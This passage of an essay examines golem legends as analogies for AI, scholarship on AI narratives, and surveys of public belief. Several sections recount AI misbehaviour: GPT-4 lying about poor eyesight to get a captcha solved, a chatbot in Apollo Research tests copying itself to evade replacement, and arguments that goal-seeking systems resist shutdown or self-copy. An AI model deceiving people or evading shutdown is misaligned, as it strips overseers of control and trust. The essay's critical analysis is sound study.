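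This reply is right up to a point. A single invented case can show that two ideas are compatible, however rarely such cases occur. Imagining Rosenberg's golem emptying bucket after bucket into a full barrel is enough to see that a perfectly obedient servant can do harm. Fiction can also supply an idea that a reader hadn't considered. *Learning from counterfactuals*, a forum post, attributes the name "fictional insight" for this to the writer Wei Dai. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an extremely intelligent machine would be humanity's last necessary invention, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. According to Musa Giuliano, Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

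Yudkowsky himself based one of his proposals about AI on an idea from a Greg Egan novel, and Musa Giuliano teases him for it. This isn't really inconsistent, because finding a hypothesis in a novel is different from treating the novel as evidence for it. In response to a question from the researcher Kaj Sotala, Musa Giuliano also suggests a sensible distinction between fictional examples that a writer chooses for a definite purpose and ready-made ones that come to mind unprompted. He concedes that vivid details can mislead people even when the writer has chosen the example carefully.

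Dennett had a related worry when he first used "intuition pump" to criticize John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any of them. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes Dennett's complaint that Searle had won agreement through "misleadingly presented thought experiments". To guard against this, a reader can change the details of a story and check whether their judgment stays the same. Making the golem out of brass would not change the lesson of the overflowing barrel, but putting a thousand golems in a thousand cities would make the rabbi's ability to rub out one letter much less comforting.

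A reader can therefore test any claim taken from a golem story by identifying what causes the result in the tale, then looking for evidence outside the tale that the same cause is present in AI systems and would work in the same way.

### The erased letter

In the Prague tale, erasing the word on the golem's forehead works because the word keeps the golem alive. That part is magic, but the teller also relies on ordinary circumstances: the golem has one body, the word is written in one place, and the rabbi can reach it. The inference to AI depends on all of these.

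Unlike a golem, an AI system needn't have a single body. Training a model produces a large set of numbers, its *weights*, which determine how it responds. The weights are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. A company that keeps every copy on its own computers is in roughly the rabbi's position, because it can shut the model down. But if the company has published the weights, or a thief has taken them, turning off its own computers won't stop the model from running on other people's.

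The AI might also copy itself. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued, in a passage that Musa Giuliano quotes, that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines unless its designers took special care. His argument about systems that pursue goals is theoretical and doesn't establish how any particular system will behave. But the hopeful inference from the golem depends on there being no copies, which someone has to check.

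The golem's single inscription also has no clear counterpart in an AI system. Stopping the running program is more like putting the golem to rest for the Sabbath, because anyone who has the weights can start it again. Deleting the weights is closer to erasing the letter, though it works only if nobody has kept a backup. A company that announces it has "switched off" a model might mean either.

Whether a maker can realistically stop a creation depends partly on access and partly on what else would stop with it. Engineers need the authority and the passwords to stop an AI system, and they need to notice in time that they should. The rabbi's household can fetch its own water once the golem is clay again. But if hospitals, banks and other companies have built their work around an AI system, its developer may be able to switch it off but be very reluctant to do so. Samuel Butler raised this possibility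 in 1863, perhaps partly as a joke. He called for the destruction of all machines and said that if this was already impossible, it proved that people had become the machines' servants and accepted it.

The rabbi's success in stopping the golem therefore doesn't show that people can shut down AI systems in general. The inference holds for a system that one company runs on its own computers, if there are no copies elsewhere, the company's staff can reach it, and nobody badly needs it. But even then, we can expect the shutdown to succeed because of how the company has arranged things, and the story provides no further evidence.

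The tale of Elijah of Chelm shows the weakness more clearly. His golem is also a clay servant made by a rabbi, and it runs on a word that he can erase. It resembles an AI system in nearly all the same ways as the Prague golem, but Elijah can't reach its forehead, and the shutdown kills him. A person who only counted likenesses would have to conclude both that developers can safely switch off a dangerous AI and that they can't. Looking at what causes each outcome removes the contradiction, because in both tales a shutdown works when the maker can reach the switch and survive using it. Engineers can investigate whether that is true of a real system. The failure of the Prague inference is no evidence that the switch will be out of reach.

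### "It's only a myth"

The opposite mistake is to reject a warning about AI because it resembles an old story. Critics have mocked the idea that machines will one day far surpass human intelligence as "the rapture of the geeks", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. They point out that the idea comes with prophets and promises of eternal life. Musa Giuliano finds many of these parallels himself, but he thinks the joke is mostly an easy way to avoid the question.

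This dismissal is also an argument from analogy, so the same test applies to it. It infers that a claim about AI is false because the claim resembles a myth. But a myth's plot isn't what makes it false, so a similar plot doesn't make the claim false either. An engineer's warning that a dam will burst and drown a valley resembles the story of Noah, but the residents should decide whether to leave based on the condition of the dam.

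A slightly different version of the dismissal holds that people fear AI because they grew up with golems, Frankenstein and killer robots, and so the fear is baseless. Philosophers call this the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from when its origin is irrelevant to whether it is true. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this to argue against bans elsewhere. The argument was bad because the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, and anyone can assess it without knowing who first acted on it.

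Boudry mainly argues, however, that origins often do matter. Participants in a Ouija séance believe that a spirit is moving the cup, but psychologists can explain the movement by tiny muscle actions that the participants don't notice. The moving cup was the only reason to believe in the spirit, so this explanation leaves the belief unsupported. Boudry thinks a belief's history is irrelevant only when solid independent evidence supports the belief.

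Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, argues that a belief's bad origin can make it unjustified without making it false. If someone formed a belief by consulting a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, the belief may well be unjustified, but the toy is right about half the time. To show that a belief is false from its origin alone, a critic would need to show that its source is usually wrong, and Klement thinks such sources are rare.

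Fiction may be an unreliable source of predictions. Musa Giuliano quotes a 1990 judgment that science fiction writers' record as prophets "has not been impressive". How much this matters depends on how specific the claim is. A random answer to a yes-or-no question is right half the time, while a random choice among 1,024 detailed scenarios is nearly always wrong. Someone who expects AI to follow the Prague legend in every detail is therefore almost certainly mistaken. The claim that some AI systems will be hard to control is much vaguer, so it doesn't face such long odds, and its resemblance to the legend isn't evidence against it.

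Learning where a story came from can remove a bad reason for believing a claim. If someone worries about AI only because generations of Jewish sages supposedly foresaw a machine that took orders too literally, they should worry less on learning that the episode comes from Yudl Rosenberg's 1909 book. The story's origin is irrelevant to someone who worries because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They may still be concluding too much from one incident, but they would have to study the incident to find out.

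## Why do scholars of AI narratives think inherited stories mislead?

The golem story is one of many about artificial servants, and researchers have begun to study these stories as a group. *AI narratives scholarship* is research on how fictional and non-fictional stories about intelligent machines affect research, public opinion and regulation. Many scholars in the field think the inherited stories cause harm, though they disagree about how.

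The best-known statement of the case is *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. It presents the conclusions of four workshops with more than 150 experts, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. It isn't a systematic review of the research, and it deals mostly with the English-speaking West. It never mentions the golem, so anyone applying its complaints to golem stories has to check that each one fits.

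### Why the machine has a body

Storytellers usually give intelligent machines a human shape. The Royal Society's first explanation is that people treat human beings as the model of intelligence, so they picture other intelligent beings, such as angels or robots, in roughly human form. People also imagine these machines doing human work. In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has golden attendants who look like living girls and do the work of human servants. Film and television also use human forms for practical reasons, because they need bodies on screen and viewers identify easily with a human actor.

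The golem that chops wood and guards the ghetto fits the explanation that artificial beings have a human shape because they do human work. The man Rava creates in the Talmud has no job, and he probably has a human shape because Adam had one.

Most AI systems in use look nothing like a mechanical man. The Royal Society (2017) gives the examples of AI that helps doctors detect breast cancer and AI that helps emergency services respond to floods. Someone who expects a mechanical man may not recognize either as AI. The same expectation distorts debate about jobs, because people who picture a robot taking a worker's place tend to overlook software that takes over a few of the worker's tasks or makes a new kind of business possible.

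The golem's physical body is most misleading when it leads readers to expect that developers can stop AI as the rabbi stopped the golem. The lesson of the overflowing barrel, that a machine may keep following an order past the point its maker intended, doesn't depend on the golem having a body.

A humanoid body doesn't have to be frightening, either. Japanese fiction also tends to give AI a body, but according to the Royal Society it more often presents the machine as a friend or a tool. The British press often illustrates AI with the Terminator, while the usual figure in Japan is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. Some Western stories don't give the machine a body at all. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people depend on and worship a system that surrounds them, until it fails. That story is more useful than the golem for thinking about a hospital that can't function without its software.

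### Four hopes and four fears

Popular stories about AI also tend to end very well or very badly. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted their contents into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity along the way |
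| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: nobody needs the people who used to work |
| Gratification: AI satisfies people's desires, including the desire for company | Alienation: people no longer need one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns that power on its owners |

In this scheme, control separates each hope from its corresponding fear. A general looks forward to having an AI army if he expects to stay in command of it, and fears it otherwise. At one of the Royal Society's workshops, a researcher presented an analysis of a database of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. Members of the public had raised the same theme in the Society's earlier discussions of machine learning. Films may have taught people to worry about control, or screenwriters may have chosen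 a worry that audiences already had. Surveys such as *Scary Robots* are needed to begin to find out which.

The Prague golem belongs with the pair of dominance and uprising. Rosenberg's rabbi makes it to protect a community that can't protect itself, and in later versions it runs amok. Other golems fit the pairs less neatly. In the Chelm tale that Arnold told, the household wants help with chores, which is a hope for ease, but it comes to fear violence, which belongs to a different pair.

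"Uprising" also suggests a servant that has decided to fight, and golems seldom decide anything. Elijah's golem and Rosenberg's both do harm without disobeying an order, but the robots in Čapek's play rebel on purpose and wipe out humanity. Classifying them all as uprisings hides the difference that matters most to an engineer, who would look for a different fault in each case.

In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) similarly argues that Cave and Dihal's categories lose the history and culture behind each story. She also objects to mixing fiction with non-fiction.

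The Royal Society argues that extreme stories crowd out others because conflict holds people's attention and a perfect world makes a dull plot. Film studios also prefer to finance what resembles earlier successes, and journalists in a hurry use familiar images. Exaggerated hopes lead to disappointment, as they did after the head of the American atomic energy agency promised in 1954 that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter". Exaggerated fears can lead governments to regulate too heavily, or to spend time on dangers that don't exist while biased software is already making decisions about people.

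But at the same workshops, some participants who knew the history of nuclear power said that fear had partly helped, by encouraging people in the field to build safety into the way they worked. This is insider testimony rather than a measured effect, but most of the report's evidence of harm is no stronger.

The report criticized many stories as exaggerated for dealing with things "decades if not centuries away", yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than eight years later. Its complaint about bodies has held up better, since those agents had no bodies. The Royal Society has since archived its *AI narratives* project page, warning that the content may not represent its current position.

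### The perfect slave

Kevin LaGrandeur, who studies literature and technology, traces the story of master and servant back to Aristotle. In the *Politics*, Aristotle imagined looms and musical instruments that could understand orders and work by themselves. He also described a slave as a living but separate part of the master's body. LaGrandeur (2013), in *Artificial Slaves, and Their Relevance Today*, finds the same idea in Renaissance drama. In one play by Robert Greene, the medieval scholar Roger Bacon tries to make a bronze head that will build a wall around England and answer hard questions in mathematics. Servants like this extend their makers' powers but are difficult to control, so the makers risk changing places with their slaves.

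*The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave* (LaGrandeur, 2012) applies the argument to modern computing. Some founders of cybernetics, the early science of control and communication in machines and animals, hoped it would secure human mastery in an unpredictable world, but LaGrandeur calls mastery and control "tenuous things". He also expected that a truly intelligent artificial servant would probably come from research on automated weapons. So far, the most capable systems have mostly come from companies that sell chatbots and programming tools. His expectation fits a story in which people build servants in order to dominate, though he had other grounds for it, including who was paying for AI research.

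LaGrandeur (2014) writes in *Ancient Definitions of Personhood and Difficult Social Precedents* that the golem had become mainly a servant by the sixteenth century. In one manuscript from that period, Samuel the Pious makes a golem that travels with him through Germany and France and waits on him. It can't speak, and its owners considered it inferior for that reason. Several Kabbalists thought speech was inseparable from reason. One of them, Bahya ben Asher, wrote in 1291 that Rava could give his creature a soul that let it move, but not the rational soul that produces speech.

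LaGrandeur compares the golem to Aristotle's "natural slave", a person supposedly fit for service because he reasons poorly. European writers later used the same idea to justify forcing American Indians into servitude. The golem therefore ranked below humans, although it was much stronger than its owner.

This history helps explain why a story about a master and a servant can make obedience look like safety. An obedient system will also obey a thief or carry out a careless order, but a developer who sees rebellion as the danger might stop worrying once the system always obeys. Dihal describes the fear of rebellion in a Cambridge lecture, arguing that the human-like qualities a machine would need to fulfil people's hopes would also let it refuse.

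Her argument fits the robots of science fiction well but fits the golem poorly, because the golem usually has no will of its own and does harm anyway. The story in which it floods the kitchen gives readers a reason to trust obedience less. LaGrandeur's criticism of servant stories is therefore strongest against versions that omit the flood and keep only the rampage.

The old link between speech and reason may mislead people in a different way now that machines talk. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in the British magazine Prospect, warns that people who associate consciousness with language are more likely to see consciousness where it doesn't exist. Kabbalists took the golem's silence as evidence that it had no rational soul, and someone who applied their test to a chatbot would have to conclude that the chatbot had one.

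### What the familiar stories leave out

Other scholars worry more about the AI stories the public never hears than about the golem or the Terminator. Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics online in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The interviewees came from fields including computing, literature, education and ethics. They were asked which stories about AI were common, who told them and which were missing.

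They described two kinds of hopeful story, one in which AI solves every problem and another in which it works something like magic. They also described two kinds of frightening story, one in which a superintelligent machine takes over and another in which AI threatens the listener's own job or safety. All of them thought this polarization was unhelpful.

Many of the stories they found missing were about ordinary things, such as gardening, cooking, dating, bird migration and care for the elderly. They also mentioned unfairness in the systems themselves. One social scientist pointed out that the same technology can detect movement in a drone's video feed and help read hospital scans. Such varied uses are hard to fit into a plot that needs a hero or a villain. Chubb and colleagues think quieter stories struggle because they aren't sensational enough to attract attention and advertising money.

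The researchers acknowledge that they studied what experts believe about the stories rather than the stories themselves. They did not count how many stories about gardening robots exist. The interviews took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and people who have since asked a chatbot what to cook for dinner have their own stories of everyday AI. The complaint about sensational stories is still plausible, and it applies to the golem, since people retell the story of its rampage far more often than the one about the silent attendant who accompanied Samuel the Pious.

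But Rosenberg's golem also fetches water for Passover, so golem stories can be about ordinary automation too. People can tell other stories about AI without giving up the golem. The Royal Society says that AI narratives "can be very helpful" in inspiring researchers and helping people debate possible futures, and that controlling them is "neither achievable nor desirable". It recommends a wider range of authors, more openness about uncertainty and more public discussion. It also suggests that researchers start with a familiar story and then explain where it goes wrong.

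Chubb and colleagues go somewhat further and want to make it harder for people who profit from the dominant stories to decide which stories dominate. They don't say in detail how to do this, and it would be difficult without some of the control that the Royal Society rejects.

### Reading a story for the wrong thing

Scholars of literature object instead that people who treat stories about AI as forecasts mistake what the stories are about. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, Hermann (2020) discusses *Ex Machina*, in which a robot woman deceives the men testing her, and thinks the film is about men who feel threatened by intelligent women. She reads the artificial workers of *Blade Runner* and *I, Robot* as slaves, whose treatment expresses a fear of being enslaved for profit and raises questions about race. Viewers who study these films to find out how robots will behave learn little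 about that and overlook the human fears and conflicts the films are about.

The golem can be misread in the same way. A programmer who treats Rosenberg's golem as an early robot may hardly notice the blood libel. But a story can be about more than one thing. Čapek meant *R.U.R.* partly as a warning about technology, so reading it that way isn't naive.

Heffernan goes much further than Hermann and argues that the idea that AI threatens human survival comes from reading fiction literally. Her main evidence is that the mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control as Samuel Butler had described in his novel *Erewhon*. The novel is a satire whose characters destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, after a long quarrel over whether to spare a device for wringing out laundry. Butler called the comparison between machines and evolving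 animals a "specious misuse of analogy". On Heffernan's account, Turing didn't recognize the satire, and I. J. Good and later the AI industry followed him.

Turing may well have missed it, but the passage Heffernan quotes also contains reasons that don't depend on Butler. He expected thinking machines to outstrip human abilities quickly because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Those reasons may be weak, but a critic has to show that, not just point out that he had read a novel. Heffernan also argues that the fear of rogue machines is an unconscious way of avoiding responsibility for the environmental damage the industry does. Even if that were true of some researchers, dismissing their arguments because of it would be an example of the genetic fallacy.

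### Stories in politics

Recent critics have paid more attention to the people who use these stories to get their way. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) study *sociotechnical imaginaries*, shared visions of the future that influence how institutions spend money and make rules. They compare one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that advanced AI could kill everyone and wants governments to halt or strictly restrict its development. The investor Marc Andreessen wants as much technology as possible, as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is concerned with the harm AI already does to marginalized people and wants communities to be able to refuse AI systems.

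People on more than one side of the debate use old stories. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that the first camp keeps returning to the idea of an off switch, the counterpart of the letter on the golem's forehead. Andreessen's manifesto associates critics of technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator, so a monster story that makes one reader cautious can help another dismiss caution as superstition.

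Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each camp presents the future of AI as already determined and so narrows the choices that governments consider. Their evidence for this is mixed. They cite Bareis and Katzenbach, who found AI described as inevitable in policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. That research concerns governments, but the three texts that Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse themselves come from campaigners and an investor, and they don't trace any law back to these texts. They also say that DAIR does not regard AI as inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion. The conclusion is also hard to apply to a group that asks governments to stop building something, since the group must think governments have a choice.

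Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, objects to everyday wording about AI more than to plots. He argues that an AI system can't act, decide or lie, because people set its goals from outside and it has no intentions. When journalists write that "the AI decided", they distract readers from the company that built it or the authority that bought it. Rehak leaves fiction aside, but saying that a golem "runs amok" similarly distracts readers from the rabbi who made it.

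His argument is more convincing about responsibility than about control. Some of his technical claims are disputable, such as the claim that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation. Even if he is right that they have no intentions, it doesn't follow that people can stop them, because something without intentions can still be hard to control, as the Chelm golem was.

### How a test became a ghost story

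People can also turn a real experiment into a monster story by leaving things out. A journalist in the science magazine Nautilus traced one such story, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television in 2024. In Harari's version, OpenAI gave its model GPT-4 a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 couldn't solve it, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, to do it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. One of the program's hosts called the example terrifying.

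The journalist found a less dramatic sequence in the transcripts. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, had told GPT-4 to hire a human and said it already had a TaskRabbit account. They gave it a false name and a credit card, dealt with the worker on its behalf, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. OpenAI's published account omitted these prompts, and Harari's version closely followed that account. GPT-4 did generate the excuse about eyesight itself. According to the journalist, the model had been trained on many complaints about captchas from people with poor sight, so the excuse was a likely continuation.

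Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told a similar story in a 2025 lecture. He said a chatbot had learned that its operators were going to replace it and had copied itself to another server because it didn't want them to shut it down. The journalist compares this with transcripts from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models. The testers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters". They also gave it a company email that explained its replacement would end that work and indicated how it could copy itself.

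Given these details, the tests are poor evidence that a chatbot has a will to live, but better evidence that a system given a goal and a way to pursue it may deceive someone or evade a shutdown. That is worrying enough if companies assign goals carelessly. In these stories, the journalist writes, people fear a machine that wants something. The golem story is less misleading here than Hinton's version because the golem wants nothing.

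When the journalist questioned him, Hinton gave an argument that doesn't depend on the test. He said that any sufficiently intelligent system that can set its own subgoals will realize it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that intelligence doesn't work that way. A person sent to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't try to seize the world's resources first, and nobody worries that a video generator will resist being turned off before it finishes a clip.

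Her coffee example does show that an agent can be intelligent without ruthlessly pursuing a goal. But people who fetch coffee also care about many other things. The two sides need to find out whether developers can reliably train machines to be similarly restrained, and the history of horror stories can't settle that question.

The Nautilus journalist suspects that AI companies publish alarming test results because fear is good advertising. The writer in Prospect complains that the industry spent years exploiting a long tradition of tales about thinking machines, from *Frankenstein* and *Erewhon* to *R.U.R.*, and that much of the press therefore accepted claims like Jacob Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, his former colleague, then put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a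 decade at more than 10 per cent. The writer accepts that AI poses real risks, including disinformation, job losses and help for people who want to build biological weapons, but thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from the companies' power.

Companies do have an interest in seeming to build something immensely powerful, and a reporter should ask them for more than a frightening anecdote. But Coxon is an awkward example, because he had just left the industry and was accusing it of recklessness. The Prospect writer also says the real counter-argument is about the framing, not the probabilities, yet a reader who wants to know whether Hubinger's 10 per cent is too high still needs an argument about them.

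## Do such stories change what people believe about AI?

Scholars who say that stories about AI mislead the public are more confident than the evidence for that causal claim warrants. Many people borrow images from films when they talk about AI, and a few minutes of reading can slightly shift their answers to a questionnaire. But there is little sign that watching a lot of science fiction makes people more afraid of AI. Researchers have mostly tested films, headlines and pictures, so their results apply to golem stories only by analogy.

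### What people say when asked about AI

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked 1,078 people in the UK how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 per cent gave a plausible description, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. The researchers, like the Royal Society, considered the association with robots misleading.

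Fiction may have led respondents to think of robots, but the survey can't show that it did. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and the specific works they named were all films or television series. A respondent could also have been thinking of real robots, such as those in a news report about a factory.

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal also asked about the eight hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI. Forty-four per cent of respondents had heard the "uprising" fear in the media or in conversation, 45 per cent were concerned about it, and 30 per cent thought it likely to come true. These figures don't establish that tales of rebellion have spread widely, because the statement that respondents saw was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". It doesn't mention a rebellion, and someone could have heard it outside a story, for example from a scientist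 on the radio.

Among respondents with lower incomes and less education, 39 per cent had heard of the uprising story, compared with 47 per cent of better-off respondents. The researchers had expected the first group to know the story well because of the Terminator pictures in British tabloids. The result doesn't rule out an effect of the tabloids, but it counts against the view that the effect is obvious.

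The survey is now mostly of historical interest, since ChatGPT came out more than three years after its publication. Newer answers to a similar question come from the United States. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind when they thought of AI. About 29 per cent mentioned robots. Eleven per cent mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named the Terminator or Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in the Terminator films. Thirteen per cent described AI causing harm or getting out of control, but only 56 people, or 3 per cent, mentioned the end of the world or a takeover by machines.

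In the largest collection of answers, *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". They collected 11,790 usable answers in twelve months of surveys between May 2023 and August 2024. They then sorted most of the answers into twenty groups, using software and their own judgment. The table shows ten of the groups.

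| AI is like a ... | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Falling |
| Assistant | 8% | Rising |
| Robot | 8% | Rising |
| Computer | 7% | Falling |
| Genie, wizard or fortune-teller | 4% | No clear change |
| God | 1% | Rising |
| Character from folklore | 1% | No clear change |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

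The golem doesn't have a group of its own. The folklore group contains only 78 answers, and Cheng and colleagues illustrate it with a fairy godmother, Icarus, an angel and the devil. More than six times as many people compared AI to a genie or another magical figure. A writer who wants Americans to recognize a story about a badly worded order might therefore do better with a genie than with a golem. But these respondents mostly used the genie to express how magical AI's abilities seem, and may not have been thinking about careless wishes.

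The researchers asked different questions, so the shares for robots (25 per cent, then 29, then 8) are not evidence of a decline. Someone who thinks AI is a robot may choose another comparison when asked what AI is like.

The golem resembles the modern idea of AI as an assistant, a servant that follows instructions and sometimes makes mistakes. Comparisons of AI to assistants, teachers and friends became more common during the study, while comparisons to computers and search engines became rarer. Few of the people making these comparisons seem to have imagined AI going on a rampage. Cheng and colleagues scored the wording of each answer for warmth, and "thief" was the only one of the twenty groups with a negative average.

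Trust in AI also varied with the metaphor people chose. Those who called AI a thief trusted it less, and those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and survey date together accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust, and the choice of metaphor added 3 percentage points. But an illustrator may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it, perhaps after finding copies of her work. Cheng and colleagues accept that their data can't show whether metaphors affect trust or trust affects the choice of metaphor.

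In earlier experiments, researchers described crime with a metaphor before asking people how to respond to it. People preferred harsher punishment when researchers described crime as a beast preying on a city, and were more willing to support rehabilitation when they described it as a virus. A single image can therefore influence opinions about policy, at least in some experiments. These results don't show that the golem has the same influence on opinions about AI, but it would be reasonable to test whether it does.

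### Borrowing a film without believing it

Short answers show which images people use, but not whether they believe them. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, half conducted before the release of ChatGPT and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students was studying science or technology, and 45 said they didn't like science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected.

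The bad futures students described were vivid and often came from films. Roughly a third of the students used a film title as shorthand, such as one who answered "Like the Matrix!" and evidently expected the interviewer to know the rest. Another described cities in flames and a civil war between people and robots, then said this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. The good futures were much vaguer. Students hoped for better healthcare or safer work but had trouble describing what life would be like. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and think it exists because films and other stories offer plenty of material for bad futures and little for good ones.

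Most of the students didn't expect the films to come true, but they thought milder versions of the problems might. This is close to Yudkowsky's remark that people don't believe in the world of *Terminator* but can easily call it to mind. The interviews support that remark better than his own recollections of conversations about AI do.

It is less certain that science fiction causes the gap. Disasters may just be easier to describe than good lives. A burning city is easier to picture than a hospital with shorter waiting times, and would be even if nobody had ever made a film about AI. Researchers could test this by asking the same students to describe good and bad futures for something that seldom appears in films, such as the pension system. If the good futures were just as vague, that would suggest science fiction contributes less to the gap.

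The interviews suggest that people can pick up a story without choosing to read or watch it. So a critic of the golem frame would only have to show that many people have absorbed the plot from somewhere, not that they have read Yudl Rosenberg. The students, however, referred to Hollywood films.

### Are science fiction viewers more afraid?

If frightening stories turned people against AI, we might expect regular viewers of science fiction to be more hostile to it. Brewer and colleagues could check this because they interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, with questions about developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI.

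People who watched more science fiction were no more hostile to AI in the first interview, and no more likely to describe it as a catastrophe. Their views also changed no differently from other people's over the six months. Support rose by 0.02 points for each step up the viewing-frequency scale, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. They were more likely to mention science fiction when asked about AI, but people who mentioned it supported AI about as much as everyone else.

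Support for AI did vary with combinations of habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, frequent viewers of science fiction supported AI more than people who never watched it (2.89 against 2.30). But among frequent viewers, those who regularly talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues were much less supportive than those who never did (1.77 against 2.65).

Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favorable news coverage in 2020 helped viewers take the friendly robots seriously and discount the menacing ones. They also suggest that menacing robots are more interesting to talk about. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't record which films people watched or what they said about them. The combinations raised the share of variation that the model explained from 48.5 to 49.3 per cent, and the researchers warn against overinterpreting this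 increase.

Interviewing people twice let the researchers allow for the views people started with, but the study wasn't an experiment. People choose what to watch, and those who choose science fiction may differ from others in ways that no questionnaire covers. The question about viewing also combined *The Terminator* with *Star Trek*, where the android Data is a loyal colleague, so the effects of hostile and friendly portrayals may have cancelled out. The result is evidence against the idea that science fiction as a whole makes people fear AI, but it is little guide to the effect of any one story.

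### What happened after a film about a friendly robot

Researchers can avoid the problem of choice by assigning stories at random. Appel, Krause and colleagues did this with 56 students in *Meaning Through Fiction*. About half watched *Robot & Frank*, a 2012 film in which an aging jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. The others watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film from the same year about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. All the students answered questions about humanlike robots that help the elderly, first after the film and again online about two weeks later.

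Students who had seen the robot film felt they had a much clearer idea of what such robots were for. They scored a full point higher than the others on a five-point scale, which is a large effect for a single viewing. Two weeks later the difference was still 0.97 points.

But the students weren't noticeably more willing to use a robot or get one for a relative (the difference was 0.16 points, with a standard error of 0.25). A study this small would probably miss any effect below about 0.7 points, so the film may still have made some students more willing. Appel and colleagues found that students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that using them fitted their principles, and that students who felt this were more willing to use them. They conclude that the film had an indirect effect on willingness. This is less secure than the result about clarity, because they assigned only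 the film at random. Students who already liked robots may have paid closer attention and so formed a clearer idea of them.

To measure clarity, the study had students rate statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". Nobody checked whether they could name the chores, or whether real robots could do them. A film about an impossible robot might have produced the same confidence. A golem story could likewise make readers feel that they understand AI much better even if most of what they learned from it was wrong.

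Appel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who had read a story later used false information from it to answer questions about the real world. This makes it realistic to worry that golem stories could change what people believe about AI. The effect was smaller when the story had a fantastic setting, possibly because readers find it easier to keep fantasy separate from what they know. That might protect readers of a golem story, but the protection could be weaker when a journalist tells the story in an article about a real AI company.

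An experiment that Martina Mara and Markus Appel published in 2015 is more relevant to the golem debate. Participants who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than participants who read a leaflet about it did. So a story can affect people differently from a plain description of the same machine, and it doesn't always frighten them. But Appel and colleagues expect worse effects from stories that present technology as a dangerous result of human pride, and most of the golem stories that people cite as warnings do this.

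A story's effect also depends on its context. Brewer and colleagues summarize a 2021 experiment, led by James Bingaman, in which people saw pictures of either menacing machines, such as Skynet, or kindly helper robots. They also read text that presented AI as a source of either social progress or uncontrollable danger. Support for AI was highest when the hopeful text came with a kindly robot and lowest when the gloomy text came with a menacing machine. A golem may therefore frighten readers more in an already alarming article than in a museum catalogue.

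### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics worry less that people will fear AI too much than that they will fear the wrong thing. Several experts whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed thought that talk of superintelligence distracts the public from more pressing problems. One said that vivid thought experiments make the dangers of superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk. Their view that such talk distracts the public is an opinion, but it can be tested.

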